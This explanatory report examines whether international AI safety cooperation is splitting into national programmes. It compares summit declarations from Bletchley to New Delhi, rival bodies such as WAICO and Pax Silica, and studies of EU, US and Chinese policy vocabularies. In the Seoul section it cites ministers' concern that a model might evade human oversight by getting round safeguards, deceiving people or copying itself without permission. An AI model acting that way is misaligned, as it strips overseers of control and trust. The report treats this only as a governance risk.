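# Is international cooperation on AI safety breaking up into national programmes, and what would that mean for safety work?

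## What cooperation on AI safety consists of, and how a split would show

International cooperation on AI safety is the set of arrangements through which governments, scientists and AI companies in different countries try to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It became a separate branch of diplomacy on 1 and 2 November 2023, when representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Fuelle and Lang (2025) write that attention shifted in early 2025 from the dangers of AI to national investment and adoption. They ask whether this leaves much room for countries to work on the risks together.

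### What governments mean by safety

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) places particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrow systems that could do similar harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so one that qualified in 2023 no longer does in 2026. The governments at the summit feared both that people would use such models to do damage and that the models would not do what their makers intended. They worried most about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

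Three years later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, published on Government.nl), which lists much the same risks. It covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as growing autonomy, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and loss of control.

Officials also use "safety" in broader and narrower senses. The Bletchley text opens with a broad one, in which safe AI is also human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Fuelle and Lang read as a narrowing to national-security risks. As of autumn 2026, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of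 Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) explains. In US official texts the term does not mean a machine that surpasses humans, as "superintelligence" does for most researchers.

### Why the risks cross borders

A few companies, mainly American or Chinese, build most of the strongest models. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the money and data that such models require. It cites an estimate that puts total AI investment at $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China, and $46 billion for France and Germany together. The gap is wide, though investment is only a rough guide to where the strongest models are built.

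A company can serve a model over the internet to users in almost any country, and if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learnt), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. If someone then uses the model to attack hospitals or banks in another country, the government there may have no power over the developer, and the government that does may see little of the damage. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a country that legislates alone also gives companies a reason to move somewhere more permissive. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) states the practical consequence in its headline and adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

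Companies also do not always make the same commitments as their home governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration, but the United States did not. Neither China nor any Chinese developer signed. Chesterman argues that a few private companies decide what to build at the frontier, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, so a list of signatory states is a poor guide to who can keep the promises.

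### The working parts

Leaders' summits bring together heads of government and company executives, and usually end in a declaration. Company pledges, such as the Frontier Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, are promises that developers make about their own conduct. These declarations and pledges are soft law, which no court can enforce. Domestic laws are binding, but each state can enforce only its own. The most elaborate is the EU's AI Act, which carries fines. Safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and develop test methods. The most prominent are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Scientific reports, the first of which the Bletchley countries commissioned, set out what researchers know about AI's capabilities and risks. Bilateral and bloc arrangements range from talks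 between Washington and Beijing to Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that works on technology supply chains.

A few parts of this cooperation don't fit neatly under any of these headings. One is the binding framework convention on AI produced in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU. Kerry and colleagues list it among many non-binding texts.

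### Many bodies do not make a split

No body stands above the others, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) defines this as an array of partly overlapping institutions with more than one agreement or authority and no hierarchy among them. Refugee policy, for example, falls under seven sets of rules, from human rights to labour migration. The lack of hierarchy matters because there is no agreed way to decide which of two conflicting international rules prevails, as a court or legislature can for domestic rules. A state that dislikes one forum's decision can therefore try another, which scholars call forum shopping. Overlap may lead to disputes over authority or settle into a division of labour.

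We therefore learn little from the number of institutions. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) argued that every field of world politics is fragmented to some degree, and that it is more useful to ask how. They looked at how closely the institutions connect, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the major players support the same institutions. Ozone protection was the least fragmented, with one treaty system and nothing significant outside it. Climate policy was more fragmented because the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, but there was enough common ground to prevent open conflict. They did find conflict over plant genetic resources, where one agreement strengthened intellectual property and another asserted each state's rights over its own biological resources. If critics of AI cooperation are right,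 AI is heading for this kind of conflict between institutions.

An early paper on this question, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), examines whether a single global body would do better than a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules. It uses "fragmentation" as a neutral term for such a patchwork. Power and cost favoured the single body. The World Trade Organization is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Separate environmental agreements worked against each other for years, as when the ozone treaty encouraged a substitute chemical that is a potent greenhouse gas. Poorer states and civil society groups also struggle to attend every forum.

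Speed and flexibility were arguments against a central body. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and a central body tends to end up with either strict rules and few members or many members and weak rules. Cihon and colleagues did not favour either approach in general. They warned that a badly designed central body, once locked in, could be worse than the patchwork, and recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps.

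The idea of a single international body revived briefly in 2023, when OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported them. Within a year the search for one institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper lists advantages of having several bodies instead: they can work on several problems at once, membership can vary with the topic, and work can start without a treaty. Kerry and colleagues came to a similar view and took as their model the internet, which keeps working when one part fails. The Carnegie paper treats cyberspace as a warning, because discord among major powers there produced extreme fragmentation. These views can both be right, since engineers and companies have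 run the internet's addresses and protocols without a central authority while governments have fought over surveillance, censorship and attack. The technical side of AI safety resembles the running of the internet, and its national-security side resembles the disputes between governments.

Chesterman, reviewing a later book by Maas, thinks the debate about institutional design is about the wrong problem. When UN members discussed institutions at their Summit of the Future in 2024, he writes, there was neither the will nor the money for anything ambitious. Design matters little if the states and companies that hold power have no reason to use it towards a common end. Cihon and colleagues had conceded something close to this in 2020, writing that the problem might be geopolitical rather than structural. Chesterman also cites a UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all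 seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. This is a serious gap in coverage, but it isn't evidence of a split, because those hundred states had never joined.

### Four ways to come apart

Fragmentation, in the sense that matters for safety, means that separate national or bloc versions replace something governments used to share. Governments can lose shared aims, rules, institutions or exchanges of information, and they can lose one without the others. For example, two governments that both fear an uncontrollable model might keep their test results secret because of that fear, while two with quite different laws might exchange findings every week.

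Aims differ when governments no longer seek protection from the same harms. It would be evidence of this if a government dropped misuse and loss of control from its stated purposes, or used the word "safety" to mean something else, such as control of political speech. It would be evidence against it if texts from different governments kept listing the same dangers. A change of name is weak evidence, since Britain removed "Safety" from its institute's name in 2025 but signed a text about loss of control in 2026.

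The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which scores countries, found that safety and security is one of only two of its indicators that remain relatively consistent priorities across regions. But *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares how the US, the EU and China treat AI as a security matter, concludes that the three may not be governing the same thing. Resolving this disagreement requires reading what each text is meant to protect, and from what, because counting the topics covered is not enough.

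Rules differ almost everywhere, and the Bletchley Declaration allowed for differences in national circumstances and legal frameworks. According to the Carnegie paper, in early 2024 the EU was adopting binding duties, China had binding rules aimed mainly at controlling information, and the United States relied on voluntary commitments. These differences become fragmentation when a developer cannot use the same evidence in two jurisdictions, or cannot obey one jurisdiction's rules without breaking another's. Duplicate tests of the same model for each market would point to fragmentation. Common technical standards would point away from it, and mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's test or approval in place of its own, would do so more strongly.

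Institutions become rivals when they claim the same task and states have to choose between them. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, announced in July 2025, may be one such rival. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) coded fifteen bodies and instruments by whom they admit and what they emphasize. Their index adds points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracts points for emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scores −2, the international network of safety institutes −1 and WAICO +2. They interpret this as a second pole forming.

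There are two reasons for caution. In June 2026 WAICO was still a proposal, and it scored one out of five for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The index also treats safety and development as opposite ends of one scale, so a body that stresses both scores near zero, and China's accompanying action plan does list safety and controllability among its principles.

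Membership is a better test. Two bodies are rivals if states that join one leave or avoid the other, but not if their memberships overlap and they share work. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a Pax Silica agreement to protect AI supply chains. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Yet Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Declaration six days earlier, and Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) relayed a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would soon sign the San Francisco Declaration too. That agreement covers sensitive technology, ports, energy and computer networks. It would compete with the safety institutes only if its members moved model testing or incident reports into it.

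Closure is the form of split in which models, test results, incident reports or people that used to cross borders no longer do. It would be evidence of closure if a government barred foreign institutes from models they used to test, halted joint publication or set new limits on where safety researchers may work. Joint tests, published findings and a working channel for urgent warnings would be evidence against it. The Paris signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, so outsiders will be able to check whether anything is published there.

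The United States and China have less existing cooperation that could break up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents in September 2026. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not yet operating in mid-November and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. This is a failure to build cooperation rather than a sign of it breaking up.

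### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- March 2024: The European Parliament passes the EU's AI Act.
- May 2024: Seoul hosts the second summit.
- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- November 2024: The network of safety institutes meets in San Francisco.
- January 2025: The Trump administration repeals President Biden's executive order on AI.
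- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; the United States and Britain do not sign its closing statement.
- February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The United States renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- July 2025: China announces WAICO in Shanghai.
- December 2025: The United States and five partners sign the founding declaration of Pax Silica.
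- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 23 September 2026: The UN Security Council meets on AI.
- September 2026: Xi Jinping visits the White House, and the US and China begin a dialogue on AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report.
- 9 November 2026: Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration.
- 15 November 2026: The United States and nine partners sign the San Francisco Declaration.
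- 19 November 2026: Date set for a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen.
- 1 December 2026: EU ministers in Brussels call for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays Politico.

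## What the summits and UN meetings have said about safety

### How governments arrive at a text

The country that hosts an AI summit chooses the theme, sends the invitations and proposes a text. Officials from the invited governments negotiate the wording, and each government then decides whether to sign. The text is not legally binding. The summits have no secretariat or fixed membership, so nobody is responsible for checking whether governments kept their promises, and the next host can pick another theme.

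Officials usually finish the text of a summit declaration before the leaders arrive. EU delegations received the Paris text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. A revised draft for New Delhi, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), reached an EU working party on 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met. This draft differs from the final declaration only in small points of wording and in its blank list of signatories.

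Speeches at a summit are poor evidence of what governments agreed there. At the New Delhi summit, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for collective solutions to AI's risks and for putting human safety at the heart of the technology (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). But the declaration his government drafted doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety".

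### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The governments present, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. Since then, both countries have signed only one of the same main summit texts, at New Delhi, and it contains no comparable statement.

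*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* set out modest follow-up. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own national policies in response. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They also encouraged developers to be open, to the extent appropriate in context, about how they planned to measure and limit harmful capabilities. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year later, so the number of signatories can change long after the summit.

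On the second day, a smaller group produced a separate text about testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They recognised the importance of governments and developers working together. China, which had joined in naming the danger, was not in this group and had no part in the testing plan, so this division has existed since the first summit.

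South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit in May 2024, which no longer had "Safety" in its title. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration of 21 May (UK government, 2024), which listed safety, innovation and inclusivity as three related goals. They also signed its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which affirmed the importance of coordinating research and gave the safety institutes a basis for working together.

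Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into much more detail the next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are not on this list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. A model might also evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

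They also listed what an assessment might examine: what a model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards hold up against attack, how people might misuse it, and what larger system it might become part of. They accepted that governments have a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of dangerous models developed in their territory.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without steps to reduce them. A promise to manage severe risks is hard to check until someone has defined how dangerous a model must be for the promise to apply. The ministers said they had an "ambition" to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in France, but they named no body to do the work. Companies signed the Frontier Safety Commitments at the same summit as the ministers'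 statement.

### Paris

France called its meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. One of its six priorities is that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The others include access for poorer countries, competition, jobs and the environment.

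One short paragraph deals with safety directly. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments they produced. They promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks to "information integrity", which usually means disinformation. They did not mention weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to prepare for this summit.

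Most of the follow-up work the signatories agreed on was in areas other than safety. Nine countries launched a platform to support public-interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN projects, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on its governance.

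Published counts of the signatories differ. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories. An early list has 73 entries, but it lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and includes international organisations, advocacy groups, research institutes and a company, Hugging Face. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Fifty-eight is the best figure for states because that list names each one, though the higher counts may include later additions.

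Six of the Bletchley countries are missing from the Canadian list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Only the American and British absences made headlines. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* noted that the United States gave no official reason. Vice-President JD Vance's combative speech at the summit suggests a motive, though he was not explaining the missing signature.

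Britain gave two reasons for not signing. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest and would keep working with France, according to Reuters. A government spokesperson also complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by CSIS. If we take this second reason at face value, Britain refused because it thought the text was too weak on security, not because it considered the subject unimportant. It may also have wanted to avoid disagreeing publicly with the new administration in Washington, but we can't tell from its statements.

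### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, produced the most widely supported text of the summit series, but also the one that covers danger the least. The declaration's seven themes include skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

The declaration comes closest to discussing safety in a passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Governments recognise there the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation. They add that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects remains important", but don't name any harm that this security should prevent. A government could therefore read the phrase as protection against hackers who steal or tamper with a model, or as protection against the dangers that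 ministers described in Seoul.

For follow-up, the signatories mostly "take note of" projects that others may join voluntarily, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text. One project, the Trusted AI Commons, would collect tools, benchmarks and good practice for anyone to adapt, which might help countries that are only beginning to test models. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the operational details thin. It also reported that many people at the summit worried instead that AI would concentrate power further, since the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

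In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, and to develop better ways to evaluate models in under-represented languages, Global Government Forum reported. The second promise bears on safety because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that its developers hardly tested. The ministers in Seoul had already asked for test methods that took account of linguistic diversity.

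The official list has 92 endorsers: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include the United States, Britain and the rest of the G7, as well as China, Russia and Iran. The lower figures still in circulation come from earlier counts. On the final day Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two organisations, which Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* and other reports gave as 88. A few days later the count was 89 countries and the EU.

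Thirty-four of the 90 states that signed in New Delhi, including Russia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Colombia, had not signed the main text of any earlier summit. But seven states that had signed in Paris, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, did not sign in New Delhi.

### The G7, the UN and the G20

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its own programme, the Hiroshima AI Process, in 2023. It led to a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and then to a framework through which companies publicly report how they manage risk. The Paris signatories acknowledged the Hiroshima process in February 2025. When the G7 leaders met at Évian in France in June 2026, their texts did not mention the reporting framework. Companies can still file reports without the leaders' encouragement. But reporting is voluntary, and political attention is one of the few things that can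 push a reluctant company to take part, so the omission removes some of the pressure to report.

UN members had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, told the meeting on 6 July that AI governance must put people at the centre, and he called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). In UN usage this means that companies, scientists and civil society take part as well as governments. The Dialogue's strength is that states can take part without a host's invitation, including those that belong to none of the smaller groups. However, it is a forum for discussion, and attending does not commit a state to anything. The next session is due in New York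 in May 2027.

Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of principles on AI. The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States, China, India and Russia, so the principles would cover the countries that build most of the strongest models. Britain would also have far fewer governments to persuade than India did at New Delhi. It could probably get American and Chinese signatures for general language, as India did. Principles as specific as the Seoul ministers' account of severe risk would be harder to agree on, but far more useful to people who test models.

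### Was safety edited out?

Critics often complain that the summits' hosts gradually edited safety out. The table compares the most widely signed text from each summit. The EU signed all four.

| Summit | States | United States | Britain | China | Severe harm in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control |
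| Seoul, 2024 | 27 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight; a plan for thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | No specific severe harm; praise for the two earlier summits |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |

The summits have moved away from safety, as the complaint says, but their titles are a poor guide to when this happened. The Seoul summit in May 2024 dropped "safety" from its title, but its ministers wrote about severe risk in more detail than those at any other summit. The Paris statement of February 2025 still used the word but no longer named specific dangers. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that placed significant emphasis on frontier risks, and contrasts all three with India's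 wider interest in development. The wording of the Paris statement doesn't support that grouping. The main change came between Seoul and Paris, before India's summit.

"Edited out" also implies a deletion, which may not have happened. The New Delhi draft of 10 February 2026 already didn't mention safety, but it was a revised draft, and earlier versions may have had more. Each host starts with a new text, so a subject can also disappear if the host leaves it out and no other government insists on it. All 27 EU member states endorsed the New Delhi text, and so did Britain, which had complained a year earlier that the Paris statement neglected national security. Some of them may have decided that a summit about development was the wrong place to press the point.

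Britain's later conduct supports this more charitable reading. In November 2026, Britain and Japan, both New Delhi signatories, signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which covers loss of control. The two governments evidently still hold the aims of 2023, but they now pursue them in a smaller group, and the summits no longer produce a common text on severe risk.

The host's aims seem to affect what a summit agrees at least as much as the number of governments does. Ninety governments will agree on less than twenty-eight, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Bletchley and Seoul had almost the same number of signatories and the second text was much more precise. Paris had twice as many signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. CSIS judges that France's approach made consensus much harder but helped it to attract interest in its AI industry, and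 France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

The wider membership is valuable in itself, because many states had stood outside the main AI initiatives. Most of the 34 newcomers at New Delhi have no companies near the frontier, so their governments have good reason to ask first for access to the technology. But we can't tell from their support for a text that mentions no risks whether they would accept duties to reduce them.

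NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reported that Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, immediately before or after the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good meeting. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also named Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to direct the preparations, and estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Safety is back on the agenda, although "safe use" could mean much less than the concern at the Seoul summit about what a model might do against its users' wishes.

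In October 2026, Swiss members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit and to aim for results that outsiders could verify, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Rösti wanted to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation and to keep regulation minimal. The government was mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state and government. This may lower the summit's profile, but ministers produced the most detailed account of severe risk in the summit series, in Seoul.

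By November the government had recommended that parliament accept the motion, according to an article by one of its sponsors, the Green MP Gerhard Andrey, in Inside IT, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*. He wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, and independent capacity to test models. Andrey is campaigning for this outcome, and the government's support for his motion does not commit any other country to it. If the Geneva summit falls short, the next opportunity in the series will be the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, according to Swissinfo.

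## How far national safety agendas differ, as measured in their documents

Governments' own laws, orders and strategies are a better guide to whether their aims have diverged than summit declarations, which are often worded vaguely so that governments will sign them together. Many commentators use examples to argue that these aims have diverged. Kettemann (2026), in *Global AI governance essential in a divided world*, sees signs of rival technology blocs in export controls on chips, limits on moving data across borders and competing standards for "trustworthy AI". But governments that fear the same harms can still differ in their rules and access to technology. An expert group led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge also saw signs of fragmentation, in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), and attributed it to countries' different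 levels of development, capacities and priorities. A few researchers have tried to measure how far the documents differ.

### One word in three networks

The most detailed attempt is *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, by Ruiyi Guo of Beijing Foreign Studies University and Bodong Zhang of the Geneva Graduate Institute. They collected official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including laws such as the EU's AI Act, orders such as President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and strategies such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They wanted to know why three powers that all write about safety and risk have rules that don't fit together. They hypothesised that each government turns a general fear of AI into something its officials already know how to handle.

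To test this, they turned each set of texts into a network of words. They first cleaned the texts and joined fixed expressions, such as "high risk", into single terms. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so they used software and a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to divide it. They then moved a window of 15 terms through each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. Each term became a point in the network, and a link between two points meant that the terms appeared together more often than they would by chance.

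The measure of "more often than chance" is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y, then:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Two terms score 1 if they only occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and below 0 if they occur together less often than that. Very common words tend to score low because they occur near so many other words, so Guo and Zhang kept some links for central terms such as "safety" based on raw counts alone.

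The researchers took three measures from each network. The first, degree centrality, is the share of the other terms that a term is linked to, and they treated the highest-scoring terms as what officials regard as the problem. The second, eigenvector centrality, is high when a term's neighbours are themselves well connected, and they treated a high score as a sign of the means by which a government acts. The third was a ranking of the terms most closely associated with "safety", or with *anquan*, the Chinese word that means both safety and security.

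| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | High risk; AI system; rights | Risk; AI; rights | *Anquan*; AI; model |
| Best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment; notified body; quality management | Education; employment; finance | Generated content; labelling; content |
| Closest to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.52); security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38); reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24); testing (0.23) |

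On this reading, AI in the EU's texts is a product that may be dangerous and must pass checks before anyone can sell it. Organisations called notified bodies carry out such checks. In the American texts, AI is a system that should work reliably, and responsibility for its risks is spread across fields such as schools, hiring and banking. In the Chinese texts, it is a source of content and services that affect social order, which the state must keep stable through testing, grading and registration.

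Guo and Zhang call the result "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three powers use the same word for different things and have no agreed way to convert between them. When EU officials ask whether a system is safe, they want to know if it meets standards for health and rights. American officials ask how likely it is to fail in a particular use, and Chinese officials ask how it affects social stability. If Guo and Zhang are right, negotiators could agree on the full wording of a declaration and their governments could still do unrelated things to carry it out.

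### How much the networks prove

The evidence for the three pictures is uneven, but it is solid for the European one. "Health" occurs 83 times in the EU texts, and almost three-quarters of the text windows that contain it also contain "safety". The AI Act repeatedly names health, safety and fundamental rights together, so the link reflects a legal formula that the EU chose and uses consistently.

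The evidence for the American picture is much weaker. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the US texts, against 154 times in the EU's and 196 times for *anquan* in China's. The analysis uses a window of 15 terms that moves one term at a time, so a word that occurs once appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows in the US texts, so each seems to occur once. The claim that Americans understand safety as sound engineering therefore rests on about two words. "Finance", one of the three terms at the supposed core of American governance, occurs six times.

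Words that occur more often in the same texts suggest another reading. "Privacy" occurs 72 times, "discrimination" 49 times and "surveillance" 42 times, and these words belong more to civil rights than to engineering. The texts are also out of date as a guide to current policy. In January 2025, the Trump administration repealed Executive Order 14110, the only American document that Guo and Zhang name as an example from their collection.

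Translation is part of the difficulty with China's documents. Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that joins technical matters to political ones. But the word covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text would put more weight on a single word than an English one even if the writers' concerns were identical. *Anquan* is also no better connected than "safety" is in the EU and US networks, since each is linked to 29 per cent of the other terms in its network. And it does little to connect other terms to each other. It scores 0.05 on betweenness centrality, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, while "algorithm" and "R&D" score almost 0.3.

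The association between *anquan* and stability rests on more evidence than the American result, since "stability" occurs at least nine times, almost always near *anquan*. Labelling may be prominent because of which documents were chosen. China has issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, as the World Internet Conference report notes, and such rules naturally place words like "add", "label" and "content" close together. Eigenvector centrality gives high scores to words in tight clusters of this kind. It can show that the words belong together, but not that the state exercises its power through them.

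Governments that use different vocabularies may still have some of the same risks to govern. Suppose a test showed that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. An official who certifies products, an engineer who worries about failures and a party secretary who worries about public order would all want to see the result, though they would classify it differently and might respond differently. The EU already has a category for such a result. Its law deals with the most capable models under the terms "general-purpose AI", which occurs 216 times in the EU texts, and "systemic risk", which occurs 132 times. Yet these terms play almost no part in the picture of AI as a certified product.

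Guo and Zhang also use their result to argue against the view that great-power rivalry causes the split. They reason that the three can't be competing over a single asset if they aren't governing the same object. But Washington and Beijing can define safety differently and still compete for the same chips, customers and engineers. Guo and Zhang accept that policy texts set out an ideal, which officials may not follow, and they recommend fieldwork on daily administration.

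### Agreement among international bodies

A much larger collection of documents gave nearly the opposite result. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, describes two years of work at Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy on 1,041 policy documents, covering a decade, from nine international bodies. These include the UN, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the African Union, the G20, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), APEC (a group of economies around the Pacific) and ASEAN (the association of South-East Asian states).

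Turbov writes that the team found similar priorities across these bodies: holding algorithms to account, preparing workers for change, protecting data, cooperating on security and using AI for health and the climate. The team had expected a split along geopolitical lines, as the usual account of US-China rivalry suggests. Turbov thinks the bodies arrived at these priorities separately because they face the same problems, and that this makes their agreement more likely to last than a negotiated one, which can collapse when a government changes.

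The bodies are less separate than this suggests. The United States, China and Japan all belong to the UN, the World Trade Organization, APEC and the G20, so the same governments helped write many of the texts. Turbov mentions that the OECD's 2019 principles became a baseline that the G20 endorsed. Some of the convergence must therefore be copying. Copied principles are still shared, but only while governments are willing to keep sharing them, so they may not survive political changes as easily as he hopes.

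Turbov's main idea is functional equivalence, which means that two different rules can count as equal if they give people the same protection. His example is transparency, which the four bodies he compares pursue in different ways. APEC's members rely on officials to consider, before a system goes into use, whether decisions made with AI's help are appropriate, and people keep the final authority over those decisions. ASEAN relies on telling citizens when an AI system affects a decision about them.

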